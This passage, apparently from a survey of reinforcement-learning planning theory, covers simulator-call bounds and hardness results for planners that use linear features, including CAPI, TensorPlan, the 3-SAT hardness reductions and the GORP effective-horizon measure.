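The 2023 method of Beck and colleagues also applies to regularized MDPs with finitely many actions. Their general theorem requires a backup that shrinks errors by a factor of γ, and the smooth maximum meets this condition, like the ordinary maximum. For two actions and γ = 0.9, the exponent of 1/ε is about 137, compared with 4 for SmoothCruiser, but the constant is much smaller. Even at ε = 10^(−6), the method would need roughly 10^1,000 calls, fewer than SmoothCruiser makes for one estimate at its threshold.

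Meunier and colleagues extended polynomial planning to a continuum of actions, where the planner can't compute the smooth maximum exactly and has to estimate it from sampled actions. The logarithm of a sample average is biased, and reducing this bias by drawing more actions makes planning time grow faster than any power of 1/ε. They instead used an unbiased randomized estimate of the logarithm, which makes the expected planning time polynomial in 1/ε and independent of the number of actions.

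Their theorem requires γL < 1, where L limits how much the estimate of the smooth maximum can magnify errors. They showed that this holds if γ is small enough, but could not say whether a large λ would also be enough. For their simpler planners, which are not polynomial, L also limits the ratio between the probabilities that the best policy gives any two actions. The condition keeps this ratio below 1/γ, so at γ = 0.99 no action can be more than about 1 per cent likelier than another.

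They tested their methods on a control problem with 20-dimensional states and actions, using discount factors from 0.4 to 0.6. Even at 0.6, the effective horizon for ε = 0.1 is only seven steps. With suitable settings, the error of the unbiased method fell as a power of computing time, but the method could become unstable with more iterations.

SmoothCruiser remained a theoretical result. Grill and colleagues called it "impractical in most situations" because it makes so many recursive calls, and hoped it would inspire more practical algorithms. One conference reviewer expected the algorithm to fall back on sparse sampling most of the time, and another regretted the lack of experimental results.

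MENTS, a more practical planner from the same year, adds an entropy bonus to Monte-Carlo tree search. According to *Convex Regularization in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020), it achieved state-of-the-art results in some Atari games and converges exponentially fast to the solution of the regularized problem. With a fixed λ, its value estimates therefore approach v_λ rather than v*.

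## 2020 onwards: linear features that make planning polynomial in the horizon

In a finite MDP with S states and A actions, a planner can avoid exponential planning time by sampling from every state instead of growing a tree. With global access to the simulator, about H³SA/ε² calls are enough to find an ε-optimal policy. Here H is 1/(1−γ), which is the effective horizon up to a logarithmic factor, and the bounds that follow omit logarithmic factors. This number of calls is polynomial in H but grows with the number of states. From about 2020, a series of planners replaced the dependence on S with a dependence on d, the number of features that describe a state and an action.

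### Sampling every state

Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2020), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, showed that the simplest method achieves the finite-MDP bound. It draws N next states for every state-action pair, treats the observed frequencies as the transition probabilities, and solves the resulting MDP with value iteration or any other accurate solver. N needs to be only about H³/ε².

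N doesn't have to grow with S because, as in sparse sampling, the planner only needs the mean of v* over the next states. Jamieson shows how the power of H depends on the analysis. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the fact that v* is at most H, and gives a bound of H⁶SA/ε² for the policy. A sharper analysis uses the variance of v*. The variances at the separate steps add up to the variance of the total discounted reward, which is at most H², so over about H steps they average only about H. The sharper analysis also avoids the extra loss from acting greedily on slightly wrong values, and the two improvements bring the bound down to H³SA/ε².

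### Replacing states with features

A feature map gives d numbers φ₁(s,a), …, φ_d(s,a) for every state-action pair, such as the speed of a robot's joints or its distance from an object. The action values of a policy π are linear in the features if there are weights w₁, …, w_d with

q^π(s,a) = w₁φ₁(s,a) + … + w_dφ_d(s,a) for all s and a

The planner can compute the features without calling the simulator, but it has to find the weights. If every policy has such weights for the same features, then d numbers describe a policy's values in all states, however many there are. The weights differ from policy to policy.

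This condition holds in every linear MDP, where the rewards and transition probabilities are themselves linear in the features:

r(s,a) = Σ φ_i(s,a) θ_i

P(s′|s,a) = Σ φ_i(s,a) μ_i(s′)

Substituting both into the Bellman equation for π gives

q^π(s,a) = Σ φ_i(s,a) × [θ_i + γ Σ μ_i(s′) v^π(s′)]

The bracketed term doesn't depend on s or a, so it is the weight w_i. For example, suppose the next state always comes from one of three fixed distributions, and the current state and action determine only the probability of each. If the rewards are also linear in these three probabilities, this is a linear MDP with d = 3. Every finite MDP is linear, with one feature per state-action pair and d = SA.

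A planner can run in polynomial time if the value function of every policy is linear in the features, which is a weaker requirement than a linear MDP. Planning can be much harder if only v* or q* is linear.

The hidden-leaf tree doesn't contradict this, because no small set of features fits it. The features must work wherever the reward is, since otherwise they would reveal its position. The value is H at one leaf and 0 at all others. Expressing every such pattern exactly takes as many features as there are leaves.

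### A few well-spread measurements

Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, gave a planner for this setting with global access. It uses policy iteration, which alternates between estimating the current policy's values and improving the policy:

1. Choose a core set, a small set of state-action pairs whose features point in well-spread directions.
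2. From each pair, simulate m episodes that follow the current policy for about one effective horizon, and average their discounted rewards.
3. Fit the d weights to these averages by least squares.
4. Switch to the policy that always takes the action with the highest fitted value, and go back to step 2.

The spread matters because the planner extrapolates from the core set to all other pairs. Suppose d = 2 and the core set has features (1, 0) and (1, 0.01). The planner then estimates the value at a pair with features (0, 1) as 100 times the difference between the two measured values, so errors of 0.1 in the measurements can produce an error of 20 in the estimate. If the core set had features (1, 0) and (0, 1), the error would stay at 0.1.

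The Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem, a 1960 result on the design of experiments, guarantees that a good choice of pairs exists for any feature map. In the version that Lattimore and colleagues use, at most 4d ln ln d + 16 suitably weighted pairs keep the error everywhere below √(2d) times the largest measurement error. For d = 10, that is 49 pairs and a factor of about 4.5.

The errors also stay bounded from round to round. If the fitted values are off by at most δ, each round multiplies the policy's loss by at most γ and adds at most 2δH. After enough rounds, the loss is at most slightly more than 2δH². This works because the rollouts measure rewards the policy actually earns. Value iteration on the same core set would use fitted values as the targets for the next fit, which could multiply the error by up to γ√(2d), or about four, in every round.

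To bring the loss down to ε, the measurements must be accurate to about ε/(√d·H²). The reward of an episode can be as high as H, so each average needs about dH⁶/ε² episodes. With about H steps per episode, d pairs and H rounds, the total is of order

d²H⁸/ε²

This is polynomial in H and contains neither S nor A. The number of actions doesn't matter because an episode simulates only the action that the policy chooses.

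### What the bound means in numbers

When d = 10, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, a tenth of the largest possible value, 44 rounds and a fitting error of 0.0045 keep the loss below 1 if the features are exact. The measurements must be accurate to within 0.001, which takes about 8 × 10^8 episodes of 110 steps from each of the 49 pairs in every round. The total is about 2 × 10^14 simulator calls, or six years at a million calls per second. In the earlier example with the same γ and ε, sparse sampling needed 10^872 calls for a single decision.

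At γ = 0.99 and ε = 10, again a tenth of the largest value, the planner needs about 3 × 10^20 calls. In the hidden-leaf tree with two actions, a deterministic planner needs at least 2^20 calls (about a million) in the first case and 2^228 (about 4 × 10^68) in the second. Exhaustive search can therefore use fewer calls, but only at the shorter horizon.

### Discovering the core set during planning

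To find a core set, the planner of Lattimore and colleagues has to examine the features of every state-action pair, so its computation depends on S even though its number of simulator calls doesn't. A list of valid states may also be hard to produce. *Efficient Local Planning with Linear Function Approximation* (Yin, Hao and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot arm that moves objects. If a planner picks arbitrary positions for the arm and the objects, many of its choices are physically impossible, with one object inside another.

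Their planner, Confident MC-LSPI, needs only local access. Its core set at first covers only the actions in the starting state. At every state that a rollout reaches, the planner computes a score for each action's feature vector φ:

φᵀ(Σ φ_jφ_jᵀ + λI)^(−1)φ, with the sum running over the core set

Here I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. A score above 1 means that the core set does not cover this direction well enough, so the planner adds the pair to the core set and restarts policy iteration. For example, if the core set contains only a pair with features (1, 0), then (0.5, 0) scores about 0.25, while (0, 0.5) scores 0.25/λ, which is very large.

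Each addition contributes a substantially new direction. Only about d such additions are possible, up to logarithmic factors, so the restarts eventually stop.

The usual analysis of policy iteration requires accurate values in all states, but the fitted values are accurate only where the core set covers the features. In their proof, Yin and colleagues therefore compare their planner with an imaginary one that receives the exact values wherever the features are not covered. The usual analysis applies to the imaginary planner. After the last restart, no rollout of the real planner reaches an uncovered state, so the two planners behave almost identically from the starting state.

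The planner makes on the order of d³H⁸/ε² simulator calls. The extra factor of d arises because each restart discards all earlier measurements. The constants are also much larger. With d = 10, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and weight vectors of norm at most 10, the settings in the theorem allow for 678 pairs and about 10^23 calls. Computation also grows linearly with A, because the planner checks the features of every action in each state it visits.

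Confident MC-LSPI returns a complete policy, stored as d weights, that is near-optimal from the starting state. It can also be used as an online planner, but losses of ε per action can add up to εH. Keeping the total loss below ε requires H times the accuracy, which takes H² times as many simulator calls per decision.

### Changing the policy only when it is safe

Weisz, György and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Approximate Policy Iteration for Efficient Local Planning in $q^\pi$-realizable MDPs*, reduced the number of calls with two changes. The first is to the policy update. Ordinary policy iteration always switches to the action with the highest estimated value, so when two actions have similar values, an estimation error can make it switch to the worse one. This can happen in many states at once, and the losses add up along an episode, which is why each round can add 2δH to the loss.

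Their method, CAPI, changes the action in a state only if the estimates show a clear improvement. If they are accurate to within δ, the condition is

estimate for the best action − δ > estimate for the current action + δ

The new policy is then at least as good as the old one in every state. Each round multiplies the remaining loss by at most γ and adds at most 4δ, so the loss settles at about 4δH instead of 2δH². With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.001, the loss is about 0.4 instead of 20.

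The second change avoids the restarts. The planner keeps a sequence of policies of increasing quality, each with its own core set. A newly discovered pair enters at the lowest level and moves up as the planner measures it. Existing measurements remain valid because a policy never changes in states that its core set already covers.

Together, the two changes reduce the number of calls to order d²H⁶/ε². Weisz and colleagues also proved a lower bound of order d²H³/ε², which holds even for linear MDPs with global access. They describe the remaining gap as a factor of H², but the two bounds differ by a factor of H³. Reducing the number of calls requires more memory and computation, and the returned policy takes about dH times as much memory as that of Confident MC-LSPI.

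The table compares the planners, including Confident MC-Politex, a second planner by Yin and colleagues that changes its policy gradually. The third column gives the number of simulator calls when the features are exact, and the fourth gives that number for d = 100, H = 100 and ε = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms. The last column gives the additional loss when the features fit only to within an error η.

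| Planner | Access | Simulator calls | Example | Loss from misfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattimore and colleagues | global | d²H⁸/ε² | 10^20 | √d·η·H² |
| Confident MC-LSPI | local | d³H⁸/ε² | 10^22 | √d·η·H² |
| Confident MC-Politex | local | d³H⁹/ε⁴ | 10^24 | √d·η·H |
| Weisz and colleagues | local | d²H⁶/ε² | 10^16 | √d·η·H |

### Features that fit only approximately

Real features rarely fit action values exactly. Suppose that for every policy, some choice of weights gives all action values to within η. Even without sampling noise, extrapolating from the core set can magnify this error by about √d, and policy iteration then multiplies it by H or H². With d = 100, γ = 0.99 and η = 0.001, √d·η·H is 1, a hundredth of the largest possible value. With H², the product is 100, the largest possible value, so any policy would satisfy the guarantee.

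Du and colleagues showed that small errors in the features can make planning take exponential time. Lattimore and colleagues reduced the argument to a single decision. Suppose one of a million options has a reward of 1 and the others have a reward of 0. Exact linear features would need a million dimensions, one for each option. But a d-dimensional space contains exponentially many directions that are almost at right angles to each other. With 11,053 dimensions, each option can have a feature vector of length 1 whose inner product with any other option's vector is at most 0.1.

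If the weights equal the feature vector of the winning option, they predict exactly 1 for that option and between −0.1 and 0.1 for all others. The features therefore fit to within 0.1 whichever option wins, and they don't help identify the winner. Any method that always finds the winner has to try about half a million options on average. Doubling the number of dimensions raises the number of options to 10^12.

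The number of trials needed to make a decision depends strongly on how much loss is acceptable. For d = 1,000, there are features for which finding an option within 2η of the best takes at least 1.8 × 10^13 trials. If a loss of 92η is acceptable, 7,746 trials are enough for any features. Weisz and colleagues extended the lower bound to MDPs, showing that any planner that guarantees a loss much smaller than √d·η·H needs a number of simulator calls exponential in d(ηH/loss)². Their own planner's loss is therefore the best possible up to logarithmic factors.

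Ordinary prediction problems don't have this factor of √d, because they depend on the average error over typical cases, and a few bad predictions do little harm. But a planner picks the action with the highest predicted value, so a single bad prediction can determine its choice.

### Bellman-complete features and large action sets

Another condition concerns the Bellman equation instead of the values of policies. Features are Bellman complete if applying one round of value iteration to any linear function gives another linear function. Rewards must be linear, and for all weights w there must be weights w′ such that

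Σ P(s′|s,a) max over a′ of w·φ(s′,a′) = w′·φ(s,a) for all s and a

where the dot stands for the weighted sum of the features. Value iteration then never leaves the set of linear functions, and each round only has to find d new weights. Linear MDPs meet this condition, and so does the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard model in control engineering. The condition makes q* linear, but the values of an arbitrary policy need not be.

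Most work on these features assumes online access, where the algorithm can only restart from the beginning. The number of episodes it needs is polynomial in d and H, but the first methods to achieve this had to solve optimization problems with no known efficient solution. *Linear Bellman Completeness Suffices for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Few Actions* (Golowich and Moitra, 2024) gives an algorithm that runs in time (HdA/ε)^O(A), which is polynomial if the number of actions A is fixed but quickly becomes impractical as A grows. It adds bonuses for unexplored directions to the rewards. Standard bonuses are quadratic in the features and destroy the linear structure, so the algorithm uses bonuses designed to preserve that structure.

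*Computationally Efficient RL under Linear Bellman Completeness for Deterministic Dynamics* (2024) noted that the problem was open for large action sets, even with deterministic transitions. Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo (2026) solved that case in *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions*, allowing random rewards and starting states. For each step of the horizon in turn, their algorithm finds a small set of policies that together reach all relevant feature directions, much like a core set made of policies.

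The number of samples and the computation are polynomial in H, d and 1/ε, even with infinitely many actions. The algorithm only needs a subroutine that finds the action with the highest linear value in a given state. With finitely many actions, it can try them all. Whether planning can also be polynomial with random transitions and large action sets is still an open question.

### What resets add

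In *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning*, Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2024) studied what a planner gains from resetting the simulator to earlier states when the value function is nonlinear, for example a neural network. Their planner, SimGolf, receives a set of candidate functions that contains q* and must find which candidates satisfy the Bellman equation.

Suppose an action gives no immediate reward and leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10. Without discounting, its correct value is 5. If the planner sees only one next state, the squared difference between 5 and the observed value is always 25, so the correct candidate looks wrong. With resets, the planner can draw 100 next states from the same state and action and average their values, which reduces the expected squared difference to 0.25. Earlier methods without resets corrected for this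 error differently, but required the set of candidates to be Bellman complete.

SimGolf also needs a limit on how many different situations the planner can encounter. For each step, there must be a single distribution over state-action pairs such that no policy reaches any pair with more than C times the probability that the distribution assigns to it. With M candidates, SimGolf needs on the order of H⁵C² ln M/ε⁴ samples.

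This covers problems where the observations are, for example, camera images with traffic moving in the background. The number of possible images can be infinite, but C is at most the number of relevant hidden states times the number of actions. However, SimGolf must find the most optimistic candidate that agrees with the data so far, and nobody knows how to do this efficiently in general.

A second planner, RVFS, is computationally efficient but needs stronger assumptions. The candidate value functions must include either those of all near-optimal policies, or v* in a process where the best action is always better than the others by at least a fixed margin. Like the linear planners, RVFS builds core sets during its rollouts and returns to them when its value estimates prove unreliable.

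Mhammedi and colleagues conjecture that SimGolf's two assumptions are not enough for polynomial learning without resets, but they have no proof.

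## 2021 onwards: when only the optimal values are linear

The planners of the previous section need features that fit the values of every policy, including very bad ones. But a planner can act well given only the optimal values, so features that fit only v* or q* might be enough. Du and colleagues left this question open in 2019, because their exponential lower bound relied on features with small errors. The answer depends largely on the number of actions. Even planners that need few simulator calls can take a very long time to compute. Unless stated otherwise, the results below are for undiscounted episodes of H steps.

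### Errors that multiply

Suppose q*(s,a) = w·φ(s,a) for all states and actions, with unknown weights w. If an episode has only one step, q* is the expected reward. The planner can then measure rewards at a core set and fit the weights, and the number of simulator calls it needs is polynomial in d regardless of the number of actions. With more steps, measuring q* requires following the optimal policy after the first action, which the planner doesn't know yet. Rollouts of any other policy measure that policy's values, which may not be linear.

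The planner can instead run value iteration on core sets, working backwards from the last step. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, showed that this takes at most about H⁵(2d)^(H+1)/ε² simulator calls. The bound is exponential in H because each step can multiply the error by 2 + √(2d). For d = 10, the error can grow by a factor of about 6.5 per step, or 1.7 × 10^16 over 20 steps.

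Roshan Shariff and Szepesvári had avoided this growth in 2020 by also assuming a small core set of feature vectors such that every other feature vector is a weighted average of those in the set. This works because a weighted average of measurements is never further off than the worst of them.

### One good action among exponentially many

Weisz and colleagues also proved that no planner can avoid exponential growth if linear q* is the only assumption. In the decision process they use for the proof, the same action a* is best in every state, and the planner has to find it. Taking a* earns a reward and ends the episode. Any other action earns nothing. It ends the episode if it repeats an earlier action, and otherwise leads to a new state with the same actions.

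In one version of the construction, the value of a* is about 0.53 at the start and at most 0.53/2^h after h wrong actions. Wrong actions can earn a reward only at the last step, where the reward is 1 with probability at most 1/(3 × 2^H) and 0 otherwise. A planner that never tries a* will almost certainly receive only zero rewards.

Each action has a vector of length 1, and the inner product of any two different vectors lies between −1/5 and 1/5. With d features, there can be about e^((d−1)/200) such actions. The weights are the vector of a* and a constant, multiplied by a small number, so a* has a much higher value than the other actions, whose values are all similar.

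The hard part of the proof is making q* exactly linear without revealing a*. A wrong action a gives no reward, so by the Bellman equation its value must equal the value of a* in the next state. That value depends on the inner product of the vectors of a and a*, so the features of a* in the next state must be scaled to match. If only a* had rescaled features, the planner could identify it immediately. Weisz and colleagues therefore rescale the features of every action a′ in the next state as if a′ were the best action. The scaling uses only the vectors of a′ and of the actions already taken, so the features are the same whichever action is a*.

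A problem with 5,528 features can have 10^12 actions. If its episodes last 40 steps, a planner needs at least 7 × 10^10 simulator calls on average to get within 0.07 of the optimal value. In general, the number of calls needed is exponential in the smaller of the number of features d and the episode length H, even with global access to the simulator. With a discount factor of at least 2/3, it is exponential in d alone.

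Only the rewards at the last step are random. If the planner could observe their exact means, about d measurements would determine the weights. Zheng Wen and Benjamin Van Roy showed in 2013 that when transitions and rewards are deterministic, a planner can learn to act optimally with at most d suboptimal episodes.

If the values of all policies are linear, the number of simulator calls doesn't depend on the number of actions, so the large number of actions isn't enough to explain the difficulty either. SimGolf, a planner by Mhammedi and colleagues, requires only that q* be among its candidate functions, but its bound grows with C, which measures how many different situations policies can reach. In the hidden-action tree, C is at least as large as the number of states at the last step.

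### TensorPlan: guess the weights and test them

A small number of actions makes the problem easier. Weisz, Amortila and colleagues (2021), in *On Query-efficient Planning in MDPs under Linear Realizability*, studied features of states, with v*(s) = w·φ(s). Their planner, TensorPlan, doesn't fit the weights to measured values. It guesses them and checks whether they satisfy the Bellman equation:

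1. Among all weights not yet ruled out, pick the w that predicts the highest value for the starting state.
2. Simulate episodes. In each state s, estimate for every action the difference between r(s,a) plus the predicted value of the next state and the predicted value of s. Follow the action whose difference is closest to 0.
3. If no action in some state has a difference close to 0, rule out all weights that fail the test in that state, and return to step 1.
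4. If enough episodes pass every test, keep w and use the same rule to choose real actions.

When the difference is 0 at every step, the expected reward of each step equals the expected drop in predicted value. Over a whole episode, these drops add up to the value w predicts for the starting state, so the policy's expected total reward equals that prediction. The prediction is at least v*, because the planner never rules out the true weights and always picks the remaining weights that predict the highest starting value.

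For example, suppose there is one feature, and its value in state s is 1. Left earns 0.2 and leads to a state where the feature is 0.5, while right earns 0.1 and leads to a state where it is 0.9. The differences are 0.2 − 0.5w for left and 0.1 − 0.1w for right. The test therefore passes only if w is 0.4, which fits a policy that goes left in s, or 1, which fits one that goes right. A planner that guessed w = 2 can discard every weight except these two.

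The remaining question is how many guesses can fail. Some action passes the test exactly when the product of all the differences is 0. In the example, this means

(0.2 − 0.5w)(0.1 − 0.1w) = 0.02 − 0.07w + 0.05w² = 0

This equation is quadratic in w but linear in the three numbers 1, w and w². With d features and A actions, the corresponding equation is linear in at most (d+1)^A products of weights, which form a tensor. Each failed test adds an equation that the latest guess violates, although the guess satisfied all the earlier ones. The new equation is therefore independent of the others and removes one more dimension, so at most (d+1)^A tests can fail. For ten features, that is 121 with two actions and 14,641 with four. Random errors in the estimates complicate the proof, but the bound on failed tests is similar.

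The number of simulator calls per episode is polynomial in (dH/ε)^A and in a bound on the size of the weights. For a fixed number of actions A, it is therefore polynomial in d and H. The table compares this bound, ignoring logarithmic factors, with the number of leaves in the full look-ahead tree. It assumes ten features, weights of norm at most H, and a permitted loss of a tenth of the largest possible value.

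| Actions | TensorPlan, H = 100 | Full tree, H = 100 | TensorPlan, H = 200 | Full tree, H = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 × 10^31 | 1 × 10^30 | 2 × 10^34 | 2 × 10^60 |
| 3 | 7 × 10^42 | 5 × 10^47 | 7 × 10^45 | 3 × 10^95 |
| 4 | 4 × 10^53 | 2 × 10^60 | 2 × 10^57 | 3 × 10^120 |

Doubling the horizon multiplies TensorPlan's bound by a few hundred to a few thousand, but each additional action multiplies it by more than 10^10, and the bound is too large to be practical in all of these cases.

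TensorPlan needs only local access and also works with discounting. If v* isn't linear, TensorPlan still does nearly as well as the best deterministic policy whose values are linear. However, it is sensitive to small errors in the features. If the features fit the values only to within η, the bound on its loss is of order η^(1/A), times a polynomial in d and H. With four actions, reducing this bound by a factor of ten requires features that are 10,000 times as accurate.

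### How many actions are too many

Weisz and colleagues also gave an example in which a linear v* doesn't help. The state is a point on a grid whose d coordinates are each −1, 0 or 1, and each action changes one coordinate by 1 or leaves the state unchanged. Every step has the same cost until the process reaches a hidden goal corner, where it stays. The optimal cost v* is proportional to the distance from that corner. Along each coordinate, this distance is 1 − x·x*, where x is the current value and x* is the goal's value, 1 or −1, so v* is linear in the coordinates. But the coordinates contain no information about which of the 2^d corners is the goal. With 50 features, 99 actions and an optimal cost of at most 2, a planner needs about 3.8 × 10^12 simulator calls per decision to keep its cost within 0.5 of the optimum.

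This example has no time limit. If episodes ended after H steps, one that started far from the goal would end before accumulating the penalty for the full distance, and v* would no longer be linear. *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs* (Weisz, Szepesvári and György, 2021) gives a harder construction that works with a time limit. In it, the planner picks corners of a p-dimensional cube and has to come close to a secret one. Each pick must differ from the previous one in at least a quarter of the coordinates, and it reduces the remaining available reward to at most 78 per cent of its previous value. A planner that runs out of picks receives a random reward with an exponentially small mean.

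The optimal values are polynomials of degree four in the coordinates of the secret corner, so about p⁴ features can represent them. A pick takes about p steps, and the process needs about p picks. This is why the theorem contains a fourth root of d and a square root of H. Once the number of actions reaches

min(d^(1/4), H^(1/2))

the number of calls is exponential in that same quantity. For 10,000 features and 100 steps, this threshold is ten actions, although the theorem applies only when d and H are large enough. It covers linear v* and linear q*, and it holds even with deterministic transitions and global access.

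Splitting a choice among 1,024 actions into ten choices between two would reduce TensorPlan's exponent from 1,024 to 2. But the split creates intermediate states, and the planner needs features that make their values linear too. The lower bound implies that there is no general way to construct a small set of such features from the original ones.

The result also showed a large difference between local and global access. Simon Du and others showed in 2021 that if v* and q* are both linear in all states, polynomially many calls are enough with global access, however many actions there are. The lower bound applies if they are linear only in the states the process can reach. The features of unreachable states can therefore contain information that a planner with local access would need exponentially many calls to obtain. In robotics, though, Weisz and colleagues consider it more realistic to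 require linearity only in reachable states, because the set of positions a robot can reach often has a complicated shape.

TensorPlan was later extended to linear q* for deterministic transitions with random rewards. The work on this extension left open whether polynomially many simulator calls are also enough for linear q* when transitions are random and the number of actions is fixed.

### Few simulator calls, long computation

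TensorPlan's bound counts simulator calls but not the planner's own computation. In each round, the planner has to find the most optimistic weights that satisfy a growing list of polynomial equations, and Weisz and colleagues didn't know how to do this efficiently. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2022) showed that, unless NP = RP, no randomized polynomial-time algorithm can find a good policy for every problem in which v* and q* are linear, even with two actions and deterministic transitions. NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. RP contains those that a randomized algorithm can solve in polynomial time, with errors only on instances whose correct answer is yes. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ.

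The proof turns a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a planning problem. A 3-SAT formula has n variables, each true or false, and a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". The task is to decide whether some assignment makes every clause true. Kane and colleagues use formulas with at most one solution.

In their MDP, each state has an assignment, and the three actions flip the three variables in the first clause that it violates. The solution satisfies this clause, so it must differ from the current assignment in at least one of these variables. One of the actions therefore always moves closer to the solution. The process pays a reward only when it reaches the solution or runs out of time. After l steps, with D variables still wrong, the reward is 1 with probability

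(1 − (l + D)/(H + n))^r

for a constant r, and otherwise 0.

The best policy corrects one variable per step, so l + D stays the same and the formula gives v* in every state. If 1 stands for true and −1 for false, D is a linear function of the solution's coordinates. The r-th power is then a sum of products of up to r coordinates, so about 2n^r features are enough to make v* linear, and the solution affects only the weights.

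With n = 100, r = 4 and H = n^r = 10^8, reaching the solution by the shortest path almost certainly earns a reward, while running out of time earns one with probability at most 10^(−24). A reasonably fast planner will almost certainly never receive this late reward, so a program can replace it with 0 and simulate the MDP without using the solution. If the planner then finds a good policy, its path ends at the solution. A polynomial-time planner would therefore solve these formulas in polynomial time, which would imply NP = RP by Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani's 1985 theorem. Increasing r rules out planners with a higher polynomial running time, because the late reward shrinks much faster than the number of features grows.

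To cover the case of two actions, Kane and colleagues split each three-way choice into two steps. TensorPlan solves such problems with polynomially many simulator calls, so the obstacle is computation time.

The assumption NP ≠ RP rules out polynomial time but leaves room for running times that grow only slightly faster. Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, obtained a stronger bound from a stronger assumption, the randomized exponential time hypothesis. It states that solving 3-SAT takes time 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0, even with randomization. For three actions, planning time is then exponential in

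min(d^(1/4), H^(1/4))

up to logarithmic factors. The 2022 construction couldn't give such a bound, because a planner with enough time would eventually see some late rewards and learn from them. The new one divides the search into rounds and forces the planner to flip variables in each. Every flip reduces the late reward, which becomes exponentially small.

They also gave algorithms whose running time is exponential only in the smaller of d and √H, again up to logarithmic factors. Linear values therefore reduce computation, since the full look-ahead tree with three actions has 3^H leaves. The two bounds nearly match in their dependence on H if the number of features may grow faster than any polynomial in H. When the rewards have no noise, the method of Wen and Van Roy plans in time of order dH, even for linear q*.

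### What an action gap changes

In the hidden-action tree, the difference in value between the best action and the others shrinks exponentially with depth. If instead the best action in every state beats every suboptimal one by at least a known gap Δ, a planner with global access needs only a number of simulator calls polynomial in d, H and 1/Δ. Du and colleagues proved this in 2019, and Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021) took it as their starting point in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*.

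The gap stops errors from multiplying. The planner again works backwards from the last step, but once its values are accurate to within Δ/2, the action with the highest estimated value is optimal. It can then measure q* one step earlier by following the optimal policy to the end, instead of relying on fitted values. For d = 10 and Δ = 0.1, measuring values at the core set to within 0.011 at every step is enough.

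Wang and colleagues showed that this advantage disappears with online access, when the planner can only restart from the beginning. Even with a constant gap, the planner may need a number of samples exponential in the smaller of d and H. Their example resembles the hidden-action tree, but it makes late steps hard to reach instead of making late rewards small. After any uninformative action that isn't certain to end the episode, the episode continues with probability between 1/6 and 1/2. Getting through 39 such steps takes at least 2^39, or about 5.5 × 10^11, episodes on average. A planner that can return to the last state it reached needs at most six tries per step on average, or 234 in total.

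Local access is enough to benefit from the gap in general. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Is Feasible for Linearly Realizable MDPs with Limited Revisiting* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gave an algorithm that runs an episode and then goes back to earlier states in it where its estimates are too uncertain. The number of samples it needs is polynomial in d, H and 1/Δ and doesn't depend on the number of states or actions. The algorithm has to know Δ, because it uses the gap to decide when to go back.

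### Between one policy and all policies

Recent work has also looked at assumptions stronger than linear q*. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (2026) returns to the assumption that all policies have linear values, and gives a computationally efficient algorithm for online access when transitions are deterministic. A 2023 algorithm for online access had required intractable computation.

*Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability* (2025) shows that planning can remain computationally hard even when the features fit the values of every policy in a restricted set. One of its proofs covers softmax policies, which give every action some probability and give higher-scoring actions more. As in the 3-SAT proof, a program can construct the features in polynomial time, so a fast planner would also solve the underlying hard problem quickly.

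## 2023 and 2024: MDPs that need only a few steps of look-ahead

The planners in the last two sections need features that fit the optimal values or the values of every policy. In many video games, a planner can choose well using only the values of the policy that picks every action at random. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, found this pattern in standard test problems and based a measure of difficulty on it.

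The measure, Laidlaw's "effective horizon", is roughly the number of steps a planner has to search exhaustively if it values the leaves by random play. It depends on the MDP's rewards and transitions, unlike the H of the earlier sections, which depends only on γ and ε. It applies to episodes of T steps, here without discounting, and is written L in the formulas below.

### GORP

The planner behind the definition is GORP, short for "greedy over random policy". It assumes deterministic transitions and works as follows:

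1. In the current state, list all A^k sequences of k actions.
2. For each sequence, simulate m episodes that begin with it and continue with random actions to the end. Average their total rewards.
3. Take the first action of the sequence with the highest average, and repeat from the next state.

With k = 1, this is the flat Monte-Carlo search that did about as well as UCT in Domshlak and Feldman's tests. Each decision takes A^k·m episodes of at most T steps, so a full episode of T decisions takes T²A^k·m simulator calls. Multiplying m by A costs as much as looking one step further ahead, and the definition therefore counts both in the same unit:

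L = min over k of (k + log_A m_k)

Here m_k is the smallest m with which GORP finds an optimal policy at least half the time. With four actions, for example, two steps of look-ahead and 64 random episodes per sequence count as 2 + 3 = 5, because 64 = 4³. The total number of calls is T²A^L, which is polynomial in the episode length T if L stays fixed or grows no faster than log T.

### When random play helps and when it misleads

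For example, suppose a tree has three steps and two actions at each step, one of which is right. The only reward comes at the end and equals the number of right actions before the first mistake. If the first action is right, the four equally likely ways to finish at random give rewards of 1, 1, 2 and 3, an average of 1.75. If the first action is wrong, the reward is always 0. One random episode per action is always enough to identify the right action, so L = 1.

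The same is true with 43 steps, where GORP needs only 2 × 43² = 3,698 calls in a tree with 2^43 leaves. The number of calls the optimistic planners need depends on the effective branching factor κ. They would have to search this tree level by level, because no reward distinguishes its branches before the end.

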